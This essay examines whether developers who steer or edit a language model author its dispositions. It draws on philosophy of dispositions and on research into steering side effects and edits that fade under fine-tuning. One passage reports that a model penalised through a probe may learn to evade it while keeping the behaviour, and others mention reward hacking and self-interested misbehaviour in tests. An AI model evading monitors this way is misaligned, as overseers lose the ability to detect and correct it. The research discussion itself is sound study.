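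Redundancy causes more trouble while the model is still learning, because training can find a way around a blocked direction, as it did with the pirate talk. Goodfire describes a similar problem with probes. If developers penalise a model whenever a probe detects something unwanted, the model may learn to evade the probe while continuing the behaviour. In its work on hallucinations, Goodfire avoided this over billions of tokens of reinforcement learning by running the probe on a frozen copy of the model. Training therefore doesn't get around every intervention, but blocking one path to a behaviour leaves the other paths and the pressure toward the behaviour in place.

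### Masks and mimics

Philosophers have long distinguished blocking a behaviour from removing the disposition to produce it. A natural first definition is that a glass is fragile if it would break when struck. *On Two Recent Defenses of The Simple Conditional Analysis of Disposition-Ascriptions* credits C. B. Martin, A. D. Smith, Mark Johnston and Alexander Bird with the best-known counterexamples to such definitions.

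Martin imagined a dead electrical wire connected to a device that senses when something is about to touch the wire and makes it live. Current would flow if you touched the wire, even though it is dead when untouched, because testing the wire changes its disposition.

In Johnston's cases the disposition stays the same, but the behaviour is a misleading guide to it. A fragile glass full of packing material would survive a knock because the packing *masks* its fragility. A gold chalice is not fragile, but it *mimics* fragility if an angel has resolved to shatter it when anyone drops it. In Bird's example, a poison taken with its antidote keeps its disposition to kill, although this dose won't.

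Steering can look like changing a disposition or like masking it. Suppose a model tends to bluff about drugs, and its developer adds a vector for doubt. The tendency to bluff seems masked, as packing masks the fragility of a glass, and the new hedging seems to mimic a disposition to admit uncertainty. When the developer removes the vector, the model bluffs exactly as it did before. Lambert lists leaving the base model fully intact as an advantage of persona vectors, but it is a drawback for a developer who hoped to change the model's character.

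Ablation is even more like a mask. On every run, the unchanged weights produce the feature for sounding authoritative, and the developer's code then subtracts it.

One use of persona vectors does leave a lasting difference. Fine-tuning data sometimes pushes a model toward an unwanted trait. If the developer adds the vector for that trait during fine-tuning, the model can fit the data without moving its weights in that direction. The developer then removes the vector after training, leaving a model whose weights never acquired the trait. Goodfire names this method among its influences. The method avoids the problem with blocked directions by supplying what training would otherwise have to build, but it doesn't change a disposition the model already has.

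### The deployed system

A defender of steering can answer that people only use the model with the vector added, and that this combined system does admit uncertainty. Similarly, a crate containing a well-packed glass is sturdy even though the glass is fragile, and the fragility doesn't matter to a customer who only handles the crate.

This seems right about the system. The angel comparison also fails, because the angel is a separate agent acting on the chalice from outside, whereas the vector is a working part of the system, like the thermostat in a heater. A heater's tendency to keep a room at 20 degrees is real, even though the heating element alone would overheat the room.

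So the developer may have authored a disposition of the whole system, meaning the model plus the steering vector, that the model lacks on its own. The extent of that authorship depends on who controls the system. A company that runs the model on its own computers can apply the vector in every conversation. But if it publishes the weights without the vector, everyone who downloads them gets the model that bluffs.

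### A vector as part of the weights

The company could avoid this by building the vector into the weights. Many layers multiply their input by a matrix $W$ and add a fixed list of numbers, $b$, called a bias. Xu and colleagues point out that steering such a layer's output amounts to changing the bias:

$$Wh + b + \alpha v = Wh + (b + \alpha v)$$

The two sides give the same output for every input. *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* (2025) implements a steering vector as a trainable part of the model's layers, and a developer could save that part with the other weights. Anyone who downloaded the saved file would get the hedging model, with no separate vector to remove.

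Adding a steering vector isn't always equivalent to adding a bias. A bias acts on every token, whereas Luo and colleagues added their vector only after the end of the prompt. *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (2025) shows that training adjusts a steering vector and a bias inside a layer differently, so the two could come to differ if the developer trained the model further. But neither difference supports the argument that steering must be a mask because removing the vector restores the original model. Any edit can be reversed if the developer has kept its details. Subtracting ROME's update from the matrix restores the old fact, but that doesn't mean ROME left the stored association unchanged.

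An intervention masks a disposition when the old tendency is still at work and something else holds it back, so reversibility is the wrong test. A mask can be a permanent part of the thing itself, as when a manufacturer seals the packing inside the glass, though some philosophers deny that internal masks are possible. Weight edits can also be masks. Hase and colleagues suggested that a fact edit may override what other layers contribute, and the model that Jose and Stastny trained to approve of reward hacking still behaved as if it had kept the old association.

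A packed glass will still break if it is hit hard enough, and a masked disposition should likewise reappear when something counteracts the mask strongly enough. For steering, the bias formula may help us find the inputs where this happens. The vector adds the same $\alpha v$ for every input, while a change to the matrix adds $\alpha\,\Delta W h$, which depends on the input. Suppose later layers produce a hedge whenever the first number in the activation exceeds 2, and the developer adds the vector $(2,1)$ from the earlier example.

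| Question | Evidence | First number, unsteered | With $\alpha = 0.5$ | With $\alpha = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do these two drugs interact? | Thin | 1.6 | 2.6 (hedges) | 3.6 (hedges) |
| Where was this minor poet born? | Thin | 0.3 | 1.3 | 2.3 (hedges) |
| What is the capital of France? | Plentiful | 0.4 | 1.4 | 2.4 (hedges) |

At the lower strength the model still bluffs about the poet, and at the higher one it hedges about Paris. No strength gets all three right, because the unsteered model registers slightly more doubt about Paris than about the poet, and adding the same amount to both cannot reverse their order. The vector makes the model hedge more readily, but which questions it hedges on still depends on its existing sense of where evidence is thin.

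Later layers in a real model are more complicated than this, so the same push can have different effects on its answers to different questions. Braun's results show how much the effects can vary, but this variation comes from the model, not from the developer's choices.

Xu and colleagues found that steering, LoRA and direct changes to a layer's weights had similar effects as their strength increased. The trait grew steadily at first and then levelled off, while text quality was highest near zero strength. This supports treating the methods as related, but a constant vector still cannot vary with the evidence, whereas changes to the weight matrix at least make that possible.

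A developer can also make the push conditional. Lambert describes activation capping, which Lu and colleagues used to stop a model from drifting away from its usual assistant character in long, emotional conversations. When $p$, which measures how far the activation points toward that character, falls below a chosen minimum $\tau$, capping adds just enough to bring $p$ back up to $\tau$. Otherwise, it does nothing. In one test conversation, a distressed user asked whether it could be just the two of them forever. The uncapped model agreed, while the capped one said that isolating oneself is unhealthy. A developer who uses capping resembles Yaffe's manipulator, who steps in only when someone strays from the intended pattern.

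A minimum level of doubt would not help with the poet, though, because any minimum high enough to make the model hedge there would also make it hedge about Paris. The developer would need a separate signal that the evidence is thin, and could then add the doubt vector only when that signal was present. If the model has such a signal and the developer can find it, the developer will have specified both when the model hedges and how much.

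## Unintended changes to other behaviour

Even if a developer manages to add a doubt vector only when the evidence is thin, the answers may also become vaguer, shorter or less friendly. Whether the developer is also the author of these changes depends partly on whether anyone could have foreseen them.

### Steering one behaviour and measuring sixty-seven

In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) measured how steering a model toward one behaviour changes others. They listed 67 behaviours, such as empathy, humour, refusal and thoroughness, and studied three models with public weights: Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B. They built a steering vector for each behaviour from about 50 pairs of prompts, then kept only the vectors that reliably changed the behaviour they targeted. That left 52 vectors for each Gemma model and 47 for Qwen.

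A model can show a behaviour only if the prompt gives it an opportunity, so Ong and colleagues used six sets of 16 prompts. These ranged from ambiguous requests ("Book me a flight") to faulty code, angry customers and borderline-harmful questions. They applied each vector at five strengths, all low enough to keep the text coherent, and collected four answers per prompt at each strength. A separate model, Gemma-4-31B, scored every answer on all 67 behaviours, mostly on a scale from 1 to 4. In total, they collected about 128,000 answers from each of the three models.

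For every prompt, they fitted a straight line to the scores as the strength increased. Let $\hat\beta_{ijp}$ be the slope of that line for behaviour $j$ on prompt $p$ when the vector for behaviour $i$ is in use, $P$ the number of prompts, and $w_i$ the width of the range of strengths. The effect of steering $i$ on $j$ is then

$$\Delta_{ij} = w_i \cdot \frac{1}{P}\sum_{p=1}^{P}\hat\beta_{ijp}.$$

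For example, if the thoroughness score fell by an average of 5 points per unit of strength, and the strengths ran from $-0.02$ to $0.02$, the effect would be $-0.2$ points. The cross-effect matrix is a table of all these effects, with a row for each steered behaviour and a column for each measured one.

Depending on the model, 33% to 50% of the tested pairs showed an effect too consistent to attribute to chance, or roughly 22 to 33 side effects for each steered behaviour. Most were small, with a median of 0.20 to 0.25 points and only 7% to 23% above half a point, but the strongest effects on Gemma-3-4B exceeded a full point. In a small check, random directions moved the scores by only about 0.007 points, even at 7.5 times the usual strength.

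These results give a selectivity of 50% to 67% when counted by behaviour instead of by response. This slightly understates selectivity, because the count includes changes a developer would want. For example, one of the 67 behaviours is "quantitative caution", which covers flagging uncertainty about numbers. A model that became more open about its doubts should score higher on it, and this increase would count toward the edit's reach.

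The side effects also have much in common. About 64% of the variation in each matrix followed a single pattern, from terse to elaborate answers. Vectors that increased initiative, for instance, also tended to add examples and explanations. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) reports something similar in a larger model, where vectors for five supposedly separate traits all shifted one general tendency to act independently. The vectors' effects therefore seem less distinct than the labels developers give them. Correcting for elaboration would not solve the problem, though, since about half of the side effects that Ong and colleagues found barely changed when they removed the main pattern.

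### Doubt and thoroughness

One of the 67 behaviours is "uncertainty disclosure", or stating a level of confidence, gaps in knowledge, or reasons for doubt. When Ong and colleagues steered Gemma-3-4B toward disclosing uncertainty, its answers became less thorough, but steering it toward thoroughness made it disclose more uncertainty. Perhaps an exhaustive answer has room to mention its limits, while an answer that repeatedly discusses uncertainty covers less of the topic.

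In 18% to 26% of the pairs where editing each behaviour affected the other, the two effects had opposite signs. All 39 such pairs on Gemma-3-4B also passed a stricter test of both effects together.

This is a direct warning to a developer who wants a model to admit uncertainty, though it rests on scores from another model. One of the researchers rated answers for 15 behaviours without seeing that model's scores, and the two sets of ratings agreed closely on four behaviours, which did not include thoroughness or uncertainty disclosure. The disclosure score also measures how openly a model expresses doubt, whether or not the evidence justifies it, so a model that hedged about everything could score very well.

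### Forecasting the effects before steering

Developers have sometimes looked for side effects by checking whether two steering vectors point in similar directions. This comparison gives the same result whichever vector the developer intends to use, so it cannot correctly predict both how steering thoroughness affects disclosure and how steering disclosure affects thoroughness if those effects differ. Even the best version that Ong and colleagues tried explained at most 23% of the variation in effects on behaviours it had not been fitted to.

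Their own method uses between 1,288 and 2,039 ordinary answers per model, with no steering at all. From these it learns a probe $r_j$ for each behaviour, which estimates the behaviour's score from the activations at a later layer. It also learns a matrix $W$ that estimates how activations at the steered layer carry through to that later layer. The forecast for the effect of vector $v_i$ on behaviour $j$ is

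$$\hat M_{ij} = (Wv_i)\cdot r_j.$$

An invented case in two dimensions shows how this can produce a reversal. Let the vector for thoroughness be $(1,0)$ and the vector for disclosure $(0,1)$. They are perpendicular, so a comparison of directions predicts no effect either way. Let the two probes also be $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, and let

$$W = \begin{pmatrix}1&-0.5\\0.5&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

| Steered behaviour | Vector at the later layer | Forecast for thoroughness | Forecast for disclosure |
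|---|---|---|---|
| Thoroughness | $(1, 0.5)$ | $+1$ | $+0.5$ |
| Disclosure | $(-0.5, 1)$ | $-0.5$ | $+1$ |

Each vector strengthens its own behaviour, but the layers in between turn the disclosure vector partly against thoroughness.

In the real models, Ong and colleagues examined the 10% of side effects that the method predicted would be largest. The method correctly predicted whether the behaviour would increase or decrease in 68% to 78% of these cases, compared with 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common direction. Simply comparing vectors was right in 66% to 75%, and the difference between the two methods could be due to chance. The new method has a clearer advantage in ranking a vector's effects, and it also covers behaviours for which nobody has a working vector.

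The forecast was better on effects that turned out to be large. When it flagged one of these, it got the direction right at least 90% of the time. But it flagged only about a fifth of them, and a developer who wanted to catch two-thirds would have to check half of all the predictions. It was also poor at predicting size. Some behaviours shift under almost any steering, and a list of those behaviours identified the largest effects better than the forecast did. However, making that list requires first steering the model many times and measuring the results.

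Developers can also predict the effects of single features, but they need to refit the method for each model. Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, tested 300 features in each of four models by adding each feature's direction to the activations. Duan measured how consistently the intervention changed the output across different texts (stability) and how many other features moved relative to the size of the change in output (collateral). The predictors were properties Duan could calculate beforehand, such as how crowded a feature's direction is by similar ones.

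Crowding was the best single predictor in GPT-2 small, while in Llama 3.1 8B the best predictor of collateral was how strongly the feature's direction acts on the output words. Duan then used the predictions to select features and tested those features on new texts. In GPT-2, the features predicted to be clean were more stable and had less collateral than those predicted to be messy. In Llama, they had about a quarter less collateral but were no more stable, and in the small model Pythia-70M, only stability clearly improved. Replacing Llama's autoencoder with one four times as large changed which of the two measures improved. So a developer may be able to choose a cleaner feature, but cannot rely on a rule learned from another model, or even from another set of features for the same model.

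### Damage to general abilities

Developers usually check for side effects by running a few standard tests after the edit. In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) examined how much protection this gives by steering four models up and down on seven behaviours. In each case, Raj chose the most effective strength that kept estimated losses on three standard tests within 3 percentage points. At these strengths, accuracy on school maths problems, which were not among the three tests, fell by about 10 points on average, though with only 64 maths questions the drop was statistically clear in 14 of the 56 cases. Steering toward hallucination and steering away from it both slightly raised the hallucination score in free-form answers.

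Raj's results concern one steering method, but newer ones have not removed the trade-off. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 23 methods on two Gemma 2 models. No activation steering method produced more of the intended effect than a well-written prompt without causing more side effects overall, and side effects generally grew with steering strength.

Fact editing can do far worse damage. *Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2024) reports that the best method then available severely affected 16.51% of unrelated facts. In *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad*, Anand (2026) made 1,000 edits in a row with five combinations of model and method, then tested general knowledge on MMLU, a set of four-choice exam questions. Three of the five edited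 models scored no better than guessing, including a Qwen2.5 model edited with AlphaEdit, which fell from 62.75% to 27.5%. The usual measure of edit success stayed at 100% throughout.

The result for the best-preserved model may matter more to the developer in the running example. Anand edited this model with a gentle form of LoRA, and its MMLU score did not change. But it became worse at choosing between its own memory and a document that contradicted it, even about facts nobody had edited. Among the quarter of decisions it was most confident about, the error rate rose from 21.7% to 34.2%. Its accuracy fell from 59.2% to 47.1% when it answered from a mixture of correct, outdated and misleading documents. Adding random noise to the weights, in amounts matched to the edits, had almost no effect on its confidence judgments. A developer who corrected a thousand facts about drugs could therefore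 weaken the model's ability to weigh evidence, which admitting uncertainty depends on.

Editing does not always cause such damage. *ManiEdit* (2026) reports that two earlier methods reduced accuracy on three language tests to near zero after 100 edits, while its own method kept scores close to the original after 500. *FisherEdit* (2026) reports stable performance on six tests, including coding and science. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports no observable loss of general ability after editing a model that fills in hidden words instead of writing from left to right. These results are encouraging, but Anand's gently edited model would also have looked undamaged to anyone who checked only its exam score.

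### Intended, foreseen and unforeseen effects

Suppose a developer steers a model toward disclosing uncertainty, and its answers become less thorough. The developer might have intended this, perhaps because the old answers rambled. If so, the developer has as good a claim to have authored the loss of thoroughness as the greater disclosure of uncertainty.

A developer can also intend a change that the cross-effect matrix lists as a side effect. For example, a developer who had read Ong and colleagues' results might steer Gemma-3-4B toward thoroughness in order to make it disclose more uncertainty.

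At the other extreme, the developer might have had no idea that thoroughness would suffer. The developer would then have caused the change without authoring it, like the psychologists who meant to make Sally bake a pie. The same would be true of someone who corrected a thousand facts and unknowingly damaged the model's judgment of documents.

The harder case is a side effect that the developer foresees but does not want. Philosophers discuss such effects mainly under the principle of double effect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* explains that this principle sometimes permits a person to cause a harm as a foreseen side effect when it would be wrong to cause the same harm as a means. In the standard example, one bomber aims to kill civilians to weaken the enemy's resolve, while another aims at a military target and foresees that civilians will die. The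 second bomber's mission would not have failed if the civilians had all escaped. In the same way, the developer foresaw the loss of thoroughness without intending it, because the edit would not have failed if the answers had stayed thorough.

It can be hard to separate unintended changes from intended ones. Steering Gemma-3-4B toward answering only what the user asked also made it give far fewer examples. Leaving out unrequested examples is so close to answering only what was asked that a developer could hardly claim to have intended one without the other. Losing thoroughness is less closely tied to disclosing uncertainty, since an answer can easily be both thorough and open about its limits.

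Ordinary language is also little help in deciding whether a developer authored a side effect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes research by Joshua Knobe suggesting that people are more willing to say someone caused an effect intentionally when they disapprove of it. They might therefore say that a developer who steered a model toward doubt "made" it careless, but that a developer who steered a model toward thoroughness "happened to make" it more open. If both developers foresaw these side effects and neither wanted them, they have the same claim to authorship.

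### Whether foresight makes a side effect part of the work

Arguably, an editor who knows what an edit will do, and makes it anyway, has made everything that results. A cook who uses a marinade for its flavour, knowing it will darken the meat, has still made a dark roast. Foresight is also one of the four measures of control, so gaining it should presumably make some difference to authorship.

The obvious objection is that developers can foresee a change without choosing it. The book *intention character and double effect* says an agent relates to an intended effect "as a seeker and as a cause", but to a merely foreseen effect only as a cause. This fits the distinction between authoring a disposition and merely causing it.

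If two developers apply the same vector at the same strength, and only one has read a forecast that thoroughness will fall, their models will still be identical. The developer who read the forecast knows more about the model, but that knowledge does not cause the answers to become less thorough, so this developer has no better claim to have authored the loss.

Foresight can still matter by changing what the developer does. Suppose two vectors increase disclosure equally, but the developer predicts that one will reduce thoroughness and the other warmth. If the developer picks the first because warmth matters more to them, the loss of thoroughness reflects that preference. A developer with different priorities would have produced a different model, and authorship requires this kind of reliable connection between the developer's priorities and the model. Choosing among features by their predicted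 side effects, as Duan did, gives developers a modest degree of this control.

Diana could always have made a different zygote, so she has unlimited control over which dispositions occur together. A developer with only one working vector has much less. They can choose not to use it, or adjust its strength to decide how much thoroughness to give up for more disclosure. That makes them responsible for the balance between the two, but not for the trade-off itself.

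### The editor who sees the forecast and proceeds

A developer may read a forecast of an edit's side effect, think it over, and go ahead. Rozeboom (2015) argues in *Side Effects and the Structure of Deliberation* that someone who does this decides on the side effect without intending it.

Rozeboom's example is a father who cannot both attend a job interview and collect his child from school. He decides to go to the interview but treats leaving the child at school as something he merely predicts. Rozeboom thinks this father has not fully settled what to do, because he has not accepted the cost that made the choice difficult. Accepting it requires both believing it will occur and a willingness that Rozeboom, borrowing a phrase from Hector-Neri Castañeda, calls "deliberate toleration". Gilbert Harman held instead that decisions should cover only a goal and the means to it, leaving side effects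 to a person's beliefs, because this demands less of limited minds. Rozeboom replies that such a decision fails to end deliberation, which is its purpose.

If Rozeboom is right, a developer who weighs the forecast and proceeds has decided to accept the loss of thoroughness, and cannot dismiss it as something that merely happened. But Rozeboom also holds that intentions, unlike decisions, guide what a person goes on to do. The developer will keep testing whether the model discloses uncertainty and adjust the vector if it stops. If a later update happens to make the answers more thorough, nobody will step in to reverse the improvement, as Yaffe's manipulator would. The developer may well have to answer for the loss of thoroughness, but is not its author in the way they could be the disclosure's author.

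Current forecasts also limit how much a developer can knowingly tolerate. Between 22% and 32% of the flagged effects go in the opposite direction to the forecast, so a developer may accept a predicted decrease and get an increase instead. The forecasts also miss many other effects. A developer who has read Ong and colleagues knows that steering will probably cause twenty or thirty side effects, but not what most of them will be.

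*Plans and their Accomplishment* describes a manufacturer who makes a rubella vaccine knowing that a few patients will die of its side effects. The manufacturer cannot say which patients will die but knows what kind of harm to expect. A developer who edits a model knows less than this. The developer can also accept a general risk of unknown changes, but without having any particular change in mind. If the edit makes the model less friendly, and the developer could not have named friendliness as something at stake, nobody is the author of that change.

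## Edits that fade under later training

A model edited to admit uncertainty may stop doing so after later training, even if that training isn't about uncertainty. For example, the company that edited the model may train it to write better code, or a hospital may download it and train it on discharge summaries.

### Fine-tuning an edited model

Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2026), in *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?*, tested 254 combinations of model, editing method, number of edits and later training. They applied up to 10,000 edits to GPT and Llama models, then fine-tuned the models on unrelated tasks, mainly commonsense reasoning questions. Besides AlphaEdit, they used MEMIT, an extension of ROME that writes many facts into several layers at once, and MEND, which uses small helper networks to turn an ordinary training step into a targeted edit. They then fine-tuned all the weights or used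 LoRA or DoRA, a variant of LoRA that treats the size and direction of the weights separately.

Fewer edits usually worked after later training. With 1,000 AlphaEdit edits in Llama 2, success on zsRE fell from 93.23% to 50.45% after LoRA training. The first figure is probably too high, given what Yang and colleagues found about such tests, but the fall is still informative because Cheng and colleagues scored the model the same way both times.

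A success rate can hide changes to individual edits, because some may start working as others stop. Cheng and colleagues therefore also report an edit flip ratio:

$$\text{EFR} = \frac{\text{edits that worked before fine-tuning and fail after it}}{\text{edits that worked before fine-tuning}}$$

Suppose a developer makes 1,000 edits, of which 900 work at first.

| | Works after fine-tuning | Fails after fine-tuning |
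|---|---|---|
| Worked before | 720 (stable) | 180 (erased) |
| Failed before | 40 (emergent) | 60 (impossible) |

The flip ratio is 180/900, or 20%, so persistence is 80%. The success rate falls by only 14 points, from 90% to 76%, because the 40 emergent edits offset some of the 180 erased ones.

The highest flip ratio that Cheng and colleagues highlight is 25.27%, for GPT-J after 10,000 AlphaEdit edits and LoRA training. But the success rate in that case fell by almost 40 points, more than losing a quarter of the working edits could explain. The two measures must count success differently, so the ratio is a rough guide to how many edits a developer would lose.

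In some configurations, edit success held steady or rose after fine-tuning. For example, full fine-tuning raised it by 3.37 points after 1,000 MEMIT edits to GPT2-XL. In another set of tests, one edit took effect only after fine-tuning. It was meant to make the model give "English" as Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue, but the model answered "United States" until it was fine-tuned. Cheng and colleagues suggest that edits made together can conflict. One may make "English" more likely while another, aimed at "Russian", makes it less likely, so erasing the second lets the first work. The final answer matches the developer's plan, but only by luck.

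When fine-tuning erased an edit, the model did not always return to its original answer. One model's answer to where Laurent Cars worked was "Paris" before the edit, "Philadelphia" after it, and "London" after fine-tuning.

### Directions that later training can overwrite

On Llama 2, LoRA training lowered the success of 100 MEMIT edits by 9.73 points and that of 100 AlphaEdit edits by 35.37 points. Cheng and colleagues think AlphaEdit's edits may fade more because of the feature that protects other facts.

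Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, begin with a matrix $K_0$ whose columns are the keys of facts the edit should leave alone, which they estimate from 100,000 Wikipedia facts. They then find the directions that those keys barely use, and build a matrix $P$ that keeps only the part of an update that acts on these directions. If $\Delta$ is the update, then

$$(W + \Delta P)K_0 = WK_0,$$

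so every protected key still gives its old value.

Suppose a store has two dimensions, all the protected keys point along $(0,1)$, and the new fact's key is $(0.6, 0.8)$. $P$ removes the part of the update that responds to a key's second number. The remaining update responds only to the first number, which is 0.6 for the new fact and 0 for the protected keys, so it can change the new fact's value without changing the protected values.

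According to Cheng and colleagues, ordinary fine-tuning can then overwrite the first position without penalty, because the model's other outputs do not depend on it. This explains why training could damage the edit, but not why it would. In plain gradient descent, the change to $W$ from one token is an error signal multiplied by that token's key. A token with the key $(0,1)$ changes only how $W$ responds to the second number, so it leaves the edit unchanged.

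Something else has to disturb the unused direction. The new training texts may have keys that lie slightly along it, or changes in earlier layers may alter the edited fact's own key. LoRA could also contribute, because it builds each update from a few shared directions, so a correction for one key can also affect others. On GPT-J, 1,000 AlphaEdit edits lost 14.57 points under LoRA but only 0.33 under full fine-tuning, although the same directions were unused in both cases.

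Cheng and colleagues also measured activations, and their findings apply to every kind of edit. Fine-tuning moved activations much further than editing had, across more layers and in a direction nearly perpendicular to the shift from editing. The edits that had moved activations least were the most likely to disappear.

### Edited facts and facts from original training

Fine-tuning can also damage what a model learned in its original training, so the loss of edited facts is more informative when compared with the loss of unedited ones. Wen and Zhang (2025), in *On the Retention of Edited Knowledge in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, edited 50 facts in GPT-2 XL and tracked 100 others that the model already knew. They then fine-tuned it in four ways: on web text, factual statements, film review classification and instruction following. They removed training texts that shared keywords with the tested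 facts to avoid teaching the model anything about them.

After editing, the model could still recall about 80% of the original facts, and fine-tuning barely changed that figure. The edited facts all worked at first, but after fine-tuning the share that still worked was generally below 80%. MALMEN, a method that trains a network to calculate edits, was a partial exception. Its edits lasted about as well as the original facts in every kind of fine-tuning except training on factual statements.

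One of the ROME edits changed the model to name Apple as the developer of Windows Mobile 6.5. It raised the probability of "Apple" to 0.992, compared with the 0.258 that the original model had given "Microsoft". Less than halfway through the first pass over the web text, "Apple" had fallen to 0.297. By the end of the second pass, "Intel" led with 0.247 and "Apple" was no longer among the top three answers. A confident answer straight after an edit is therefore little evidence that the edit will last.

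Wen and Zhang suggest that original facts last longer because they appeared in the training data in many different wordings and are stored across many layers. But the edited facts were false, so they may also have faded because they conflicted with other facts the model had learned. A fairer comparison would include edits that agree with those other facts.

A later experiment casts some doubt on the explanation from varied wording. In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) used ordinary training to teach Qwen3-4B invented facts one at a time, such as that Zorvathine is a metal that melts when cooled below −10°C. They taught each fact either by repeating the same statement or through 24 varied examples. After twenty facts, the model correctly answered 1% of questions about the earlier ones when taught by repetition and 46% when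 taught with varied examples.

The researchers taught a model one fact and then ten more. They varied the training on the first fact and the later training separately to see which determined whether the first fact lasted.

| Training for the first fact | Accuracy on it after ten repeated facts | Accuracy on it after ten varied facts |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated statement | 9.0% | 47.8% |
| Varied examples | 7.8% | 44.2% |

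How long a fact lasted depended almost entirely on how the later facts were taught. Teaching the first fact in varied wording did nothing to protect it, though 24 examples are far fewer than a model's original training contains. O'Neill and colleagues note that repeating a statement also changes the weights more than varying its wording does, so the size of the later changes may matter as much as the variety of the wording.

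An edit's persistence therefore depends partly on later changes to the model, including further edits. Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ForgetBench*, measured an edit's half-life, the number of later edits after which accuracy falls to half its starting level. For AlphaEdit, it was 452 on Qwen-2.5 7B but 39 on Llama-3 8B. On a DeepSeek model, AlphaEdit's edits hardly faded over 500 later ones but had almost no reach, with accuracy 93 points lower when Gu and colleagues reworded the questions. *EngramEdit* (2026) reports that keeping new facts in a separate memory, which the model uses when relevant, gave better persistence and reach through 5,000 successive edits.

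### When the edit stays and the behaviour goes

It would be natural to assume that later training removes a behaviour by undoing the edit behind it. Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026), in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, found otherwise. They built steering into the weights of five models to make their answers shorter. If $d$ is the direction for brevity and $a$ the strength, the edit is

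$$W' = W + a\,dd^{T}W,$$

which amplifies whatever a layer already writes along $d$. In response to requests for a brief summary, average length fell from 107.8 tokens to 60.7. After ordinary fine-tuning on a general set of questions and answers, it rose only to 68.6.

Individual models varied widely around this average. In three Llama models the answers stayed as short as before or became shorter, while in SOLAR they returned to their original length. Across all the experiments, including those on a second behaviour that the training data opposed more directly, steering faded more where the data worked against it. But fine-tuning never reversed more than 0.79% of the edit to the weights. Glass and colleagues infer that fine-tuning had restored the old behaviour by another route, though they did not trace it.

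So a developer could inspect the weights, find the edit almost intact, and still have a model that no longer behaves as intended. Authorship of a disposition depends on how the model behaves, and only testing that behaviour can show whether the disposition has lasted.

Facts can also remain in a model that no longer states them. When O'Neill and colleagues' model failed every question about an earlier fact, it typically kept 69% of the increase in probability that training had given the original statement. Most of its wrong answers contained newer facts. Edits can also leave older knowledge in the model. *One Mask to Rule Them All* (2026) reports that removing under 10% of the edited weights reversed over 70% of edits that the researchers had not used to choose those weights. *The Truth Beneath the Tokens* (2026) describes a method that recovered about 80% of the old facts through the prompt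 alone. Many fact edits therefore seem to mask the old facts, which may be one reason the edits fade.

### How long trained-in behaviour lasts

Training on documents changed models more deeply than fact editing did, so its effects might also last longer. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (de la Fuente and Conmy, 2026) tested this on two versions of Qwen3-32B that Li and colleagues had trained to follow a written philosophy of impermanence. The training was meant to reduce self-interested misbehaviour in test scenarios. Li and colleagues trained both versions on examples of good answers, but first trained one of them on documents about the philosophy.

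De la Fuente and Conmy then trained both versions on the model's own answers to generic questions. At the worst point, the version trained only on examples had lost 88% of the improvement, and the version trained on the documents first had lost 39%. Scores on a difficult science test rose during the same training, so a developer who checked only general ability would have thought the model was getting better. These figures come from one run per version, but the gap is wide.

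The wider evidence is mixed. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* cites one study in which the effects of such documents lasted through reinforcement learning and another in which they tended to disappear when developers trained the model to reason. Changes to the original training data seem to last better. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports that models originally trained on more positive text about AI remained better behaved after identical later training on over two million conversations. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) cites Ji and colleagues, who found that further fine-tuning quickly erases behaviour learned in fine-tuning but not behaviour learned in original training.

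A trait can also fade faster in a model's behaviour than inside the model. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) describes traits passed down through ten generations of models. The share of answers that showed the trait fell from 0.556 in the first generation to 0.211 in the tenth, while a probe's measurement of the trait inside the model levelled off at roughly half its value in the original teacher.

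### A drawing in sand

A disposition is a standing tendency, so one that disappears under ordinary later training may never have fully existed. In this respect it seems different from a drawing in wet sand, whose maker is still its author after the tide washes it away.

But a glass that its maker melts down after a minute was still fragile for that minute, because many different knocks would have broken it. In the same way, if an edited model admitted uncertainty about drugs, poets and unopened files throughout March, it had that disposition in March, whatever an update did in April. The update changed the model, as melting changed the glass, so it doesn't count as a situation in which the March model failed to hedge.

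Fading can still be evidence that an edit never produced the disposition. If a day of training on code removed the hedging that an edit had introduced but left the model's other habits alone, the developer would have reason to suspect that the edit had covered only a few kinds of question, or had masked the model's bluffing. This evidence is indirect, since training can also remove a real disposition. The developer would learn more by testing how widely the model hedges before the update.

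Persistence also matters when the developer set out to make something lasting. Suppose a lifeguard writes "Deep water" in the sand below the tide line, meaning to warn swimmers all summer. He is the author of the inscription, but the tide washes it away by evening and the beach still has no warning sign. A developer's plan can fail in the same way if "the model" means a product that keeps its name through many updates rather than one set of weights. If the developer wants one release to admit uncertainty, the disposition has to last only as long as people use that release. If the developer wants the company's assistant to admit uncertainty from year to year, an edit that fades at the first update makes them the author of one version's disposition, not the assistant's.

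The argument against authorship is therefore right to require that edits persist through later training when the product will keep being trained, but this requirement is too strong for a single release. Cheng and colleagues' results are evidence against a developer's claim to have shaped an assistant's lasting character with a fact-editing method, but not against the claim of a developer who edits a finished model, tests it and makes no further changes.

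### Whose training removed the disposition

When a developer's own later training removes a disposition, the developer controlled every cause of the loss. This is a more serious failure of control than damage by a stranger, but the developer can do more to prevent it. O'Neill and colleagues' results suggest choosing later training data with earlier changes in mind. De la Fuente and Conmy found that timing matters too. The new behaviour lasted and general ability recovered when they mixed the model's own answers to generic questions into the training from the start, but the behaviour faded when they added those answers afterwards.

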